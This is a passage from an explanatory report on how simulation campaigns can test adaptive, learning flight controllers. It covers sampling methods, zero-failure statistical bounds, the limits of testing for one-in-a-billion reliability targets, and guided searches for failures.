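Engineers can reduce the number of runs by testing only part of the grid. Thompson and colleagues varied 11 settings, and a full grid with five values for each would have taken 49 million runs. They instead divided each setting's range into fifths and required every combination of fifths for any three settings to appear in at least one run, which took only 487 runs. This works well if a failure depends on no more than three settings. Any four settings have 625 combinations of fifths, so 487 runs must leave at least 138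 of them untested.

Strictly speaking, Monte Carlo simulation means drawing the value of every parameter at random for each run. Engineers can then choose any number of runs, however many parameters there are. Random draws also let engineers put a statistical bound on the failure probability, which a grid does not.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly. For 100 runs, it divides each parameter's range into 100 equally likely slices and draws one value from each slice. It then combines the values of the different parameters at random, using each value in exactly one run.

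Which method finds a failure depends on the shape of the failure region, the set of conditions under which the controller breaks a requirement. If there are ten parameters and the region covers a fifth of each one's range, it fills 0.2¹⁰ of the space, or about one ten-millionth. With 10,000 uniform random runs, the chance of hitting it is about 0.1 percent. Latin hypercube sampling does no better, because it divides each range into slices but combines them at random, so each run has the same chance of landing in the region. A grid with values at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of each range always hits the region, but it takes 9.8 million runs. The same number of random runs would have a 63 percent chance of hitting it.

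The guarantee depends on how the values are spaced. Five evenly spaced values that include the minimum and maximum lie at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the range, so a region a fifth of the range wide can fit between two of them. If the region's position is random, this grid hits it only about 6 percent of the time with the same 9.8 million runs.

A grid can easily miss a failure that depends on a narrow band of one parameter. Suppose the controller fails whenever the delay is in the top hundredth of its range, whatever the other nine parameters are. The first grid includes no delay above 90 percent of the range, so all 9.8 million runs miss the failure. A hundred random runs have a 63 percent chance of finding it, and a hundred Latin hypercube runs always find it.

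Random sampling is therefore good at finding failures that fill a fair share of the parameter space, even when there are many parameters. If a failure region fills 4 percent of the space, 100 runs have a 98 percent chance of hitting it at least once. Random sampling is poor at finding rare combinations, and Jacklin notes that flight safety also requires stability at the "corner cases". Engineers can test the corners separately by setting every parameter to its minimum or maximum, which takes only 1,024 runs for ten parameters, but a nonlinear controller's worst case may lie elsewhere.

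### What online learning adds

Because an online-learning controller's weights depend on the earlier flight, engineers have to vary the weights too. Testing every combination of five values for each of the F-15's 23 weights and ten other parameters would take 5³³, or about 10²³, runs. Most of these runs would be wasted because real flying never produces most combinations of weights, but nobody knows in advance which ones it does produce.

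The alternative is to start every run with the same weights and let the simulated flight change them. Engineers then have to vary the flight history. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports a simulation in which the weights changed abruptly when the commanded altitude switched, then gradually settled. A failure just after such a switch therefore tests the controller with different weights than a failure in steady flight. Ten manoeuvres can be flown in 3.6 million different orders, and testing each order means simulating a whole flight instead of a ten-second run.

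The Citation flights suggest that testing conditions one at a time is not enough. Konatala and colleagues report that the roll controller met its specifications with the flaps up, at 15 degrees and at 40 degrees when the crew set them beforehand, though it oscillated slightly at 40. It also coped when the flaps moved to 15 degrees and back while it was learning. But it did not meet the specifications in either of the two trials in which the flaps went on to 40 degrees and returned through 15. Moving flaps disturb any controller, so the learned parameters may not have been the cause.

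Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by testing controllers separately, as Konatala and colleagues did with the pitch controller and the one for roll and yaw. Testing every combination of five values per parameter would take about 394,000 runs for the two controllers separately, compared with 1.2 billion for all 13 parameters together. Separate testing is valid only if the two controllers barely affect each other. That is a reasonable assumption for a healthy aircraft but not for one with a jammed stabilator, where a pitch command also causes a roll.

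None of these methods makes a campaign exhaustive. Airspeed, mass and gust strength vary continuously, so some values between the tested ones always remain untested. A finite set of runs can cover these gaps only if engineers also show that the controller's behaviour changes little from one test point to the next. Classical analysis shows this for fixed gains at one flight condition. For online learning, engineers would have to bound how much the effect of a small change in conditions can grow as the weights adapt. Features such as dead zones and actuator limits can also make the behaviour change abruptly.

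### What developers run now

Recent research papers report campaigns of about 100 to 1,000 runs. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) tests an aircraft controller trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. It uses 1,000 runs with random starting values for six quantities: airspeed, two airflow angles and three rotation rates. These runs cover the six quantities about as densely as a grid with three values of each. The paper calls the campaign an empirical check, and the runs do not vary the aerodynamics or the disturbances.

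*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses 1,000 runs per test set and concentrates on failures. In each run, a randomly chosen actuator sticks at one of nine positions at a random time. In a second set, an actuator moves erratically for 1 to 10 seconds, a kind of failure not included in the controller's training. This is a useful addition for a controller meant to handle unforeseen damage, although the developers still had to think of the failure.

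Conventional controllers get campaigns of similar size. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026) compares two rocket-landing controllers that do not learn, with 500 runs each. The adaptive rocket controller mentioned earlier had 100 runs on each of two missions and followed its path in all of them. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) gives an example with 100 trials in which the wind rises from 0 to 5 metres per second in steps of 1, to find where each controller's performance breaks down.

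These are research demonstrations, and a company seeking certification might run far more. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) calls for extensive Monte Carlo simulation before any flight test, because a controller can pass the stability checks for a linear model and still be unstable at the same flight condition once nonlinear effects are included.

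Some campaigns also test the controller with its learning switched off. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) presents a controller that learns online and tests its robustness by varying five aerodynamic terms by up to 30 percent. For those runs, the developers fixed the weights at the values reached after 40 seconds of learning, so the results describe a frozen network. For the Citation, Konatala and colleagues recommend a Monte Carlo simulation as the final step before clearance, but their robustness results come from a search for the worst combination of uncertain parameters.

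*AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) reports 1,000 runs, with adaptation on, of a spacecraft controller whose parameters change during operation. The paper states that the campaign was not meant to prove stability under arbitrary changes to those parameters.

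## What does a campaign without failures prove?

The adaptive rocket controller that passed all 100 of its runs on each mission could still fail on one flight in a hundred, because a controller with that failure rate has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 runs in a row. A campaign without failures can still give an upper limit on the failure probability. The calculation is short and works for any controller, learning or not, but the result depends on several assumptions that more runs cannot check.

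### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all runs drawn from some distribution of conditions. A single run passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, this chance falls to 5 percent at n = 2,995. Engineers who see 2,995 clean runs can therefore conclude that p is below one in a thousand, unless something happened that had at most a 5 percent chance. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. The condition is

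(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For small p, n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 99 percent confidence, n is about 4.6/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% campaign on one processor at one second per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
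| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

By the same formula, the rocket controller's 100 runs without a failure put its failure probability on each mission below 3 percent, and 1,000 such runs would lower that bound to 0.3 percent.

The 95 percent means that a controller that misses the target would pass such a campaign at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the controller has a 95 percent chance of meeting the target. If a company tests 20 designs that only just miss the target, it should expect one of them to pass.

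A campaign can also tolerate a few failures if engineers decide beforehand how many they will accept. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple formula for a number of runs that is always sufficient. With one failure allowed, the formula gives 6,444 runs to rule out a failure probability of one in a thousand, while the exact requirement is about 4,740.

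### Estimating a failure probability

When failures are common, engineers may want to estimate p instead of bounding it. The natural estimate is the fraction of runs that failed. Hoeffding's inequality, one of a family often called Chernoff bounds, limits the chance that this fraction is wrong by ε or more:

probability of an error of at least ε ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Estimating a failure probability to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes 18,445 runs. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many, about 1.8 million. Estimating it to within one in a billion would take 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so for very rare failures the zero-failure bound takes far fewer runs.

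Neither formula contains the number of parameters. However many uncertain parameters a run depends on, it either passes or fails, and every run has the same probability p of failing, as in tosses of a biased coin. *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (2007) includes an example with 100 uncertain dimensions and 119,830 samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same sample size for an error of half a percentage point and 99.5 percent confidence, in any number of dimensions.

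Engineers have sometimes confused the number of random runs needed to estimate a failure probability with the number needed to cover a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Stengel and Ryan, in *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, judge a random campaign by the grid it would equal. By that measure, 10,000 runs with ten parameters amount to fewer than three values per parameter. This fairly describes how thinly the runs cover the space, but the probability estimate is just as good as with one parameter. The runs can bound the probability of failure without showing where in the space the failures are.

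### Three billion flight hours

The airliner target is a rate per flight hour, not a probability per run. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when T is about 3/λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours, or 1.8 × 10¹¹ one-minute runs. At one second per run, 10,000 processors would finish them in about seven months.

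In 1993, Butler and Finelli published a more discouraging calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. At that rate, they expected the first failure to take 10 billion hours of testing, or 114 years with 10,000 copies of the system on test. They did not think faster testing could solve the problem, because a flight control program handles ten or more inputs per second and testing an input often takes longer than processing it in flight.

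A desktop simulation that runs a minute of flight in a second avoids that limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster and cheaper computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether engineers can trust the test set-up and the check that marks each run as a pass or fail. The limit still applies to simulators that contain the real flight computer, because they run in real time. A hundred of them would need about 3,400 years to complete 3 billion hours of testing.

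Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) give a higher figure in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, writing that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours. The zero-failure formula requires that many hours only for a target about a hundred times stricter than one in a billion.

The seven-month figure also holds only if every minute of flight is equally risky. In the earlier example, sensor noise took ten minutes to push the gain to a dangerous value, so a one-minute run would end before the gain became dangerous. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure probability changes during a mission, engineers have to start tests from random states typical of each moment in it. For a learning controller, simulating whole flights is simpler. This takes no more computing, since 1.5 billion two-hour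 flights also add up to 3 billion hours. A large company could afford that, so computing cost is not the most fundamental limit on what a campaign can prove.

### Splitting the target at the damage

Most of those 3 billion hours would simulate a healthy aircraft, although the adaptive part is there for damage. Engineers can save most of the effort by starting each run with damage. Suppose, for illustration, that serious damage occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. The controller may then fail in one damage case in 10,000, because

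10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

About 30,000 clean runs support a claim of one in 10,000, and a single processor can finish them overnight.

The one in 10,000 has to hold in the conditions in which damage occurs, but the multiplication does not require damage and controller failure to be independent. If birds mostly strike aircraft at low altitude, runs at cruising altitude are the wrong sample. The damage rate also needs evidence. If damage is ten times as frequent as the engineers assumed, the combined rate is ten times what they calculated. On an airliner, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would still apply.

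The most important assumption is that the adaptive part never harms a healthy aircraft. The full sum is

loss rate = rate of losses on healthy aircraft + 10⁻⁵ × failure probability after damage

If learning destabilises a healthy aircraft once in a million hours, the total loss rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the one-in-a-billion target, even if the controller survives every damage case. Such a controller could still save lives overall. If half of all damaged aircraft would crash without it, it would reduce losses from 5 per million hours to one, but passengers on healthy aircraft would bear the new risk.

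Jacklin warned that a malfunctioning adaptive controller could "make a healthy aircraft un-flyable". Nguyen likewise considers incorrect learning worse than no learning and lists as a requirement that adaptation should do no harm. Showing by testing that a controller meets this requirement takes the full 3 billion hours of healthy flight, so the decomposition reduces the testing needed only for the damage part.

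Designers can reduce the amount of testing needed by keeping the adaptation off until a detector reports damage. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. The adaptation can then be allowed to destabilise a healthy aircraft in one in a million false alarms, and engineers can support that limit with 3 million failure-free runs. They would also have to show that false alarms are no more frequent than assumed and that the detector does not miss real damage.

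### When the distribution is wrong

All these bounds apply to the distribution from which the engineers drew their runs. An example in Stengel and Ryan's paper shows how much this matters. A controller with very high gains controls an unstable system, and the only uncertain quantity is how strongly the control acts, as a multiple of its nominal value. The system is sure to be unstable if this multiple is outside the range 0.9902 to 1.0001.

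The probability of instability for the same controller varied with the assumed distribution. It was 1 percent when values were spread evenly over that range. It was 33 percent for a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of half the range's width, mainly because about 32 percent of such a curve lies outside the range. With a standard deviation of about 9 percent of the nominal value, it rose to 96 percent.

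Rare failures are even more sensitive to the assumed distribution, because their probability depends on its far tail. Suppose a controller fails when a gust is more than six standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, the probability of this is about one in a billion. If the real standard deviation is 20 percent larger than the engineers assumed, the same gust is only five standard deviations above average, and failures are 290 times as frequent. Measuring a distribution that far into its tail takes a very large number of observations.

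If the distribution leaves out the failure region, no number of runs will reveal the failure. For example, a controller that fails only when the elevator's effectiveness drops below 60 percent of normal would pass every run in a campaign limited to the 10 percent range used for the Citation.

Control theorists have looked for a distribution that is safe to use when the true one is unknown. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu study this problem for uncertain parameters that each have a minimum and a maximum. Such results help engineers choose the shape of the distribution, but they still have to choose the bounds, and for unforeseen damage the bounds are harder to choose than the shape.

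### When every run has the same error

An error in the simulator can undermine a campaign in the same way. Suppose a fast-learning controller tolerates delays of up to 0.01 seconds, as in the earlier example, but the delay is 0.005 seconds in the desktop model and 0.02 in the real aircraft. The controller can pass every simulated run and then become unstable in the first real flight that repeats the manoeuvre. Gusts and masses may vary independently between runs, but every run has the same wrong delay. Varying the delay would expose the problem only if the engineers suspected it and chose a wide enough range.

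Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, accounts for such doubts with a simple weighted average. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10 percent have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³ per flight, almost all of it from the models that were wrongly certified.

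The same calculation applies to a simulator. If engineers are 99 percent sure that it is accurate enough, and the controller would fail in one flight in 100 if they are wrong, the overall failure probability is at least 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. More runs do not reduce this number. To reduce it to one in a billion, the engineers would have to be 99.99999 percent sure of their simulator, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that much confidence.

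Strigini suggests supporting the main claim with a more modest "backup claim" that would hold even if the main one were wrong. For an adaptive controller, the backup claim could be that the pilot can switch off the adaptation and still land. Evidence for this would lower the second factor in the product. Safe operation without surprises gradually lowers the first factor, but only after the aircraft has entered service.

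### Pass criteria, independence and design changes

A clean campaign means that no run broke the criteria, but failures may have occurred that the criteria don't catch. If they catch only one failure in ten, 2,995 clean runs support an upper bound of one in 100 on the failure probability instead of one in 1,000. If the simulation doesn't calculate structural loads, the runs give no bound on structural failures. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that a mismatch between the specification and the real world also limits accelerated testing, because the tests leave out the same real-world features as the specification.

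The formula (1 − p)^n also requires independent runs. If 10,000 processors all start their random number generators from the same value, 180 billion runs include only 18 million different ones. Successive minutes of one flight are not independent either, since the network's weights carry over. The runs of a grid or a Latin hypercube are also not independent draws, so engineers can't simply use the number of those runs as n. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes a more cautious approach to tests whose results may be related.

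Finally, the design has to stay the same throughout the campaign. When Thompson and colleagues repaired the roll network, they created a new controller, and earlier passes were no longer direct evidence about it. For a learning controller, an unchanged design means the same code, learning rule and starting weights. The weights may change during a run, because that is part of what the run tests. But if the aircraft keeps its weights from one flight to the next, a campaign in which every run starts with the same weights tests only the first flight.

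Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers can extrapolate from the trend in failure probability instead of restarting the tests after each repair. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

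If engineers tune a controller by trying 1,000 combinations of gains on the same runs and keep one that passes them all, it may have passed by luck. Alamo and colleagues therefore bound the chance that any candidate passes despite a failure probability above the limit. In the simplest version, engineers divide the permitted 5 percent chance of this error among the 1,000 candidates, which raises the number of runs from 2,995 to about 9,900. They can also test the chosen controller on 2,995 new runs.

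### Average and worst case

Even if all these conditions hold, the bound limits only the average failure probability over the conditions being sampled, and the probability in a particular condition can be much higher. Suppose one damage case in 20,000 is a stabilator jammed at a particular angle, and the controller loses the aircraft every time this happens. In a campaign of 30,000 damage runs, this case has a 22 percent chance of never coming up. If it doesn't come up, and the controller handles everything else, the engineers will correctly report a failure probability below one in 10,000.

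A worst-case guarantee would cover that pilot, because it applies to every condition in a stated set, however rare. Engineers have to specify the limits of the set, but they don't need to know how likely each condition is. But Alamo and colleagues note that many worst-case problems in control are so hard to solve exactly that engineers have to use approximations, which can be overly conservative. An engineer might then reject a good controller because of a danger that the approximation introduced.

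A random campaign does not establish the worst case. If engineers record the highest structural load in 2,995 runs, they can say with 95 percent confidence that at most one further run in a thousand would exceed it, but not by how much. The highest load in the campaign might be 70 percent of the design limit, and a later run might reach 150 percent.

The one-in-a-billion target is an average, so a random campaign is the right kind of test for it. The rule against catastrophic single failures is closer to a worst-case requirement, and random runs can't show that a controller meets it, even if none of them fail.

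### The argument against testing alone

In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot demonstrate extreme software reliability by testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini argued the same that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a paper prompted by the one-in-a-billion requirement for some civil aircraft equipment. They considered statistical testing, extrapolation from repairs, backup systems and good engineering practice, and concluded that even all of this evidence combined would often fall short by several orders of magnitude.

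Butler and Finelli concentrated on a method of avoiding long tests that resembles the damage decomposition. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. Engineers would then need to test each version only for the one-in-a-million rate, and could calculate the joint rate by multiplication.

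The assumption that versions fail independently is weak, because programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers also cannot establish independence at the level they need by testing. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will probably show no joint failure, although independent versions might have failed together only once in 10 billion hours. To rule out joint failures at the target rate, engineers would need the same long test they were trying to avoid.

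Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and that it moves as technology improves. They denied having set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000, although other writers often cite them for it. Testing can now show more because simulation takes little computing time and engineers can do far more runs, but the limit also depends on confidence in the simulator, which has improved much less.

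A system may be more reliable than testing can demonstrate. Bishop illustrates this by assuming 100 critical systems per aircraft, each demonstrated to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours. If they actually failed that often and every failure were fatal, the world's civil jets would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The accident statistics he cites show about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes. Conventional avionics must therefore be far more reliable than testing alone can show, but adaptive controllers have no comparable service record in civil aviation.

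### Prior evidence and other replies

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Most other replies supplement the test results, usually with evidence from before the tests. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine the two. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible value of p, and updates it after the runs without failures. An optimistic prior can make a short campaign look like strong evidence, so the debate is then about what the prior is based on.

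Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that assessors find it hard to state a prior that captures all of their beliefs and nothing more. With the conservative method, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) uses this method to derive worst-case values for the probability that software will keep running without failure.

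Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no faults, and has no opinion about how often it would fail if it did have faults. After n clean runs, the least favourable assumption is that a faulty program fails about once in n runs, which is rare enough to have escaped notice but frequent enough to matter. The probability that the next run fails is then at most about 0.039/n. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes 39 million clean runs. An assessor who initially considers every failure probability equally likely needs about a billion clean runs.

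That greatly reduces the testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) think good development practice naturally provides this kind of evidence, because it bears on whether software is free of faults and not on a particular failure rate. The method suits an adaptive flight controller less well. No controller can recover from some kinds of damage, so nobody can be 90 percent sure that it never fails. If the assessor claims only that p is probably below one in a million, the conservative calculation can't give a figure below one in a million, however many runs are clean. The Lyapunov proofs could supply prior evidence, but only to the extent that their assumptions hold on a damaged aircraft.

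Bishop himself replies that engineers repair software after it fails in service. He supposes that a system has one dangerous fault, that each failure gives investigators a 10 percent chance of finding and fixing it, and that one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. If the airlines ground the fleet during each repair attempt, they can expect 10 failures and 0.01 accidents over the fleet's lifetime, whatever the failure rate. If they keep flying and each attempt takes three months, they can expect 0.021 accidents, or 1.3 per billion flight hours in his example.

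The method still works even if the tests underestimated the failure rate. Bishop admits that early users may face a higher risk and that regulators do not currently accept such arguments. The method also relies on something other than the controller saving the aircraft in 999 of every 1,000 failures. After severe damage, there may be nothing else to save it. If one failure in ten were fatal, the expected number of accidents would rise from 0.01 to 1.

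In their work on stochastic robustness, Ray and Stengel use Monte Carlo simulation for a more modest purpose. *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness* treats the probability of instability as a measure of how well a design copes with uncertainty, and relates it to the designer's choices. *Application of stochastic robustness to aircraft control systems* uses this measure to evaluate three controllers for an aircraft with forward-swept wings. *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems* (Stengel and Ryan, 1991) adds confidence intervals, so that an engineer can tell whether a difference between two designs could be due to chance.

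Comparing controllers does not require estimating a failure probability near one in a billion, and the comparison can be useful even if the absolute numbers are wrong. In Stengel and Ryan's example with uncertain control strength, a controller with lower gains was unstable in 48 percent of cases at a standard deviation of about 9 percent, against 96 percent for the high-gain controller. These analyses cover linear systems with fixed gains, for which the computer can check stability without simulating a flight. Adaptive controllers need full simulations, and an error in the simulator can distort the ranking as well as the absolute numbers. For example, a model that leaves out delay will favour the controller that learns fastest.

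## Can simulation search for failures instead of sampling blindly?

Most random runs of a good controller pass, and engineers learn little from a pass about where the failures are. If a controller fails in one run out of 100,000, they need about 300,000 random runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. A guided search can find one much sooner, either by using the results of earlier runs to choose later ones or by choosing runs that cover more combinations of conditions. But engineers can't use the fraction of those runs that fail as an estimate of the failure probability, because they did not draw the runs from the operating distribution.

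### Following the slope towards failure

NASA's Langley Research Center used a tool called RASCLE (Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation) to look for instability in as few runs as possible. It connects to an existing nonlinear simulation and varies the parameters of the learning system along with the operating conditions. According to Jacklin, a gradient algorithm identifies the direction in which stability decreases fastest. In general, a gradient search works like this:

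1. Choose starting conditions and a number that measures how stable the aircraft is.
2. Change each parameter slightly, one at a time, and rerun the simulation to see how the number changes.
3. Move all the parameters together in the direction in which the number falls fastest.
4. Repeat until a run fails, the number stops falling or the parameters reach the edge of their ranges.

The second step takes one extra run per parameter. With the F-15's 23 weights and ten other parameters, each round takes 34 runs, so 20 rounds take 680. The five-value grid would take about 10²³. Jacklin reports no results from RASCLE on the F-15 controller, so it is hard to judge how well the method works there.

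A gradient search can also move away from failures. In the earlier example, a fixed-gain controller with a gain of 2 tolerates a delay of 0.60 seconds. Suppose the actual delay is 0.2 seconds, damage can leave the control surfaces with 40 to 160 percent of their normal effect, and engineers use the tolerated delay as their measure of stability. The tolerated delay falls to 0.56 seconds at 110 percent effectiveness and rises to 0.66 at 90 percent, so the search moves upwards. It stops at 160 percent without finding a failure, because the controller still tolerates 0.41 seconds there. But below 50 percent, the controls are too weak to stabilize the aircraft, even with no delay. The search misses these failures because the tolerated delay rises to almost a full second as effectiveness falls towards 50 percent.

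Engineers could avoid this trap by also measuring how much control effectiveness the aircraft can lose. Choosing a measure is harder with a learning controller, because the classical margins don't apply while the weights are changing. Engineers might instead use the largest tracking error in a run. Any such measure has to change gradually as the controller approaches failure. If the simulation suddenly produces an undefined number, as the F-15 research model did, the search has no trend to follow toward the failure.

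Another remedy is to start from many different points, or to use a global search that keeps testing distant conditions while it refines the worst one found so far. In *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite search this way for the worst pilot inputs and the worst combination of aircraft uncertainties at the same time. Searching both together would be useful for a learning controller, since the pilot's inputs also determine what the network learns. A global search takes more runs, though, and can still miss a narrow failure region.

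### Covering combinations and sorting the results

At NASA's Ames Research Center, engineers developed a method that needs no measure of stability to choose its runs. The method, called n-factor testing, covers every combination of settings for any n parameters, usually two or three. Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues describe it in *Parametric Analysis of a Hover Test Vehicle Using Advanced Test Generation*. Twenty on/off parameters have more than a million combinations, but 11 tests cover every setting of every pair, and 26 cover every setting of every three. A campaign with three-way coverage goes roughly as follows:

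1. Divide the range of each continuous parameter into a few bins.
2. List every combination of bins for the first three parameters.
3. Add the remaining parameters one at a time. For each, choose bins that cover as many new three-way combinations as possible in the existing tests, then add tests for any that are missing.
4. Draw a random value from each chosen bin and run the simulation.
5. Score the runs and look for patterns in the results.

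The method assumes that simple bugs depend on one or two inputs and only obscure ones depend on many. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues cite "anecdotal evidence" that a small set of such tests catches most coding errors. Instability in a feedback loop may depend on more inputs than a coding error does. In the earlier scalar example, it depends on five: the aircraft's own growth rate, the gain, the learning rate, the stick input and the delay.

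For the last step, the Ames team used two programs. One of them, AutoBayes, generates code that sorts runs into groups with similar behaviour. It works from an engineer's short statistical description of the data, for example that each group's measurements follow bell curves. The code calculates how likely each run is to belong to each group, uses those probabilities to update the groups' averages and spreads, and repeats. It doesn't need pass or fail labels, so it may reveal a cluster of strange flights that no pass criterion catches.

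TAR3 looks for the smallet set of input restrictions that makes a chosen outcome much more common. In an example from a spacecraft re-entry simulator with 24 parameters, Gundy-Burlet and colleagues labelled the 25 percent of runs that came closest to the target as "best". Among runs with parameter c between 0 and 0.34 and parameter f between 0.68 and 1, 82 percent were "best". TAR3 ranks restrictions by the factor by which they raise the average score. If a "best" run scores 2 and any other run scores 1, this restriction raises the average from 1.25 to 1.82, a factor of 1.46.

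The second-ranked restriction was nearly the opposite, with c high and f low, and 79 percent of those runs were "best". The outcome evidently depends on the combination of c and f, so an engineer who studied one parameter at a time could miss the effect. To find failures, engineers reverse the points assigned to the outcomes so that TAR3 looks for restrictions that make bad outcomes more common.

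Thompson and colleagues used TAR3 to look for a pattern in the failures among their 487 runs of the F-15 research model. TAR3 could combine up to four settings in a rule, but found only one setting that mattered on its own. That setting, the roll gain, was a clue to the fault but not its cause.

To find the cause, they used a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states software can reach. It ran out of memory during its first pass through the full simulation loop. The team then recorded the roll network's inputs and output and found a moment when ordinary inputs produced an undefined output. They gave the model checker only those inputs and the roll network's code, and it traced the problem to the unchecked exponential.

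The tools worked well together for diagnosis, but the study is weak evidence that n-factor testing finds rare failures. More than half of the runs failed, so ten random runs would have had a 99.9 percent chance of exposing the problem.

### Predicting runs that nobody has done

Another way to save runs is to fit a fast statistical model, or emulator, to the simulator's results. The emulator predicts the outcome of an untested run and gives the uncertainty of its prediction. In *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* (2012), He, Lee and Davies built one for an early simulator of the second-generation F-15 controller.

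Their emulator uses Gaussian processes, which assume that similar inputs give similar outputs. If two runs differ by a distance d in one parameter, a common formula for the correlation between their results is

correlation = exp(−r d²)

where r expresses how quickly the output can change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers expect a peak roll rate of 100 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 40, before they run anything. A run with a gain of 0.50 then gives 180. With r = 100, the correlation at a gain of 0.55 is 0.78, so the emulator predicts 100 + 0.78 × 80, or about 162, with a standard deviation of 25. It gives a 7 percent chance that the roll rate will exceed 200. At a gain of 0.30, the correlation is only 0.02, and the prediction is almost the same as before the run.

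This assumption does not hold where a small change in a gain turns a stable flight into an unstable one. He and colleagues therefore split the parameter space into regions and fitted a separate process in each. Their emulator also predicted first whether a run would fail and, if so, when.

They varied eight conventional controller settings and three learning rates, but kept the initial altitude, the initial speed and the pilot's inputs the same. Of 967 runs, 569 failed. They fitted the emulator to 867 runs and tested it on the other 100. It missed 3 of the 62 failures and raised false alarms for 8 of the 38 successes. A model fitted only to failures predicted the time of failure with an average error of 34 time steps, about a third of a second.

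These results are good, but they are for a controller that failed more than half the time. Of the 569 failures, 498 came within the first 280 time steps, or 2.8 seconds. When He and colleagues tried to predict early, middle and late failures separately, the emulator misclassified all five late failures in the test set. They attribute this to a lack of training examples, which will always be a problem for rare failures.

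Engineers could use the emulator to screen 100,000 candidate runs of a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs. If its error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 95 of the 100 failures, along with 21,000 harmless runs. Simulating only the flagged runs would cut the number of simulations by a factor of about five and miss about five failures. In practice the error rates would probably be worse, because the emulator would have so few failures to learn from.

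An emulator is more useful for locating the boundary between passing and failing conditions, which He and colleagues left as a next step. He (2012) took up boundary detection in *Variable-length Functional Output Prediction and Boundary Detection*, a dissertation on an adaptive flight control simulator. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* cites a 2015 paper by He on finding such boundaries with active learning, in which the computer chooses the most informative next run. That run is often one the emulator predicts is about equally likely to pass or fail. Ten well-chosen runs can locate a single boundary in one parameter to a thousandth of the parameter's range, but with 11 parameters the boundary is a ten-dimensional surface, and mapping it takes far more runs.

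### Adaptive stress testing

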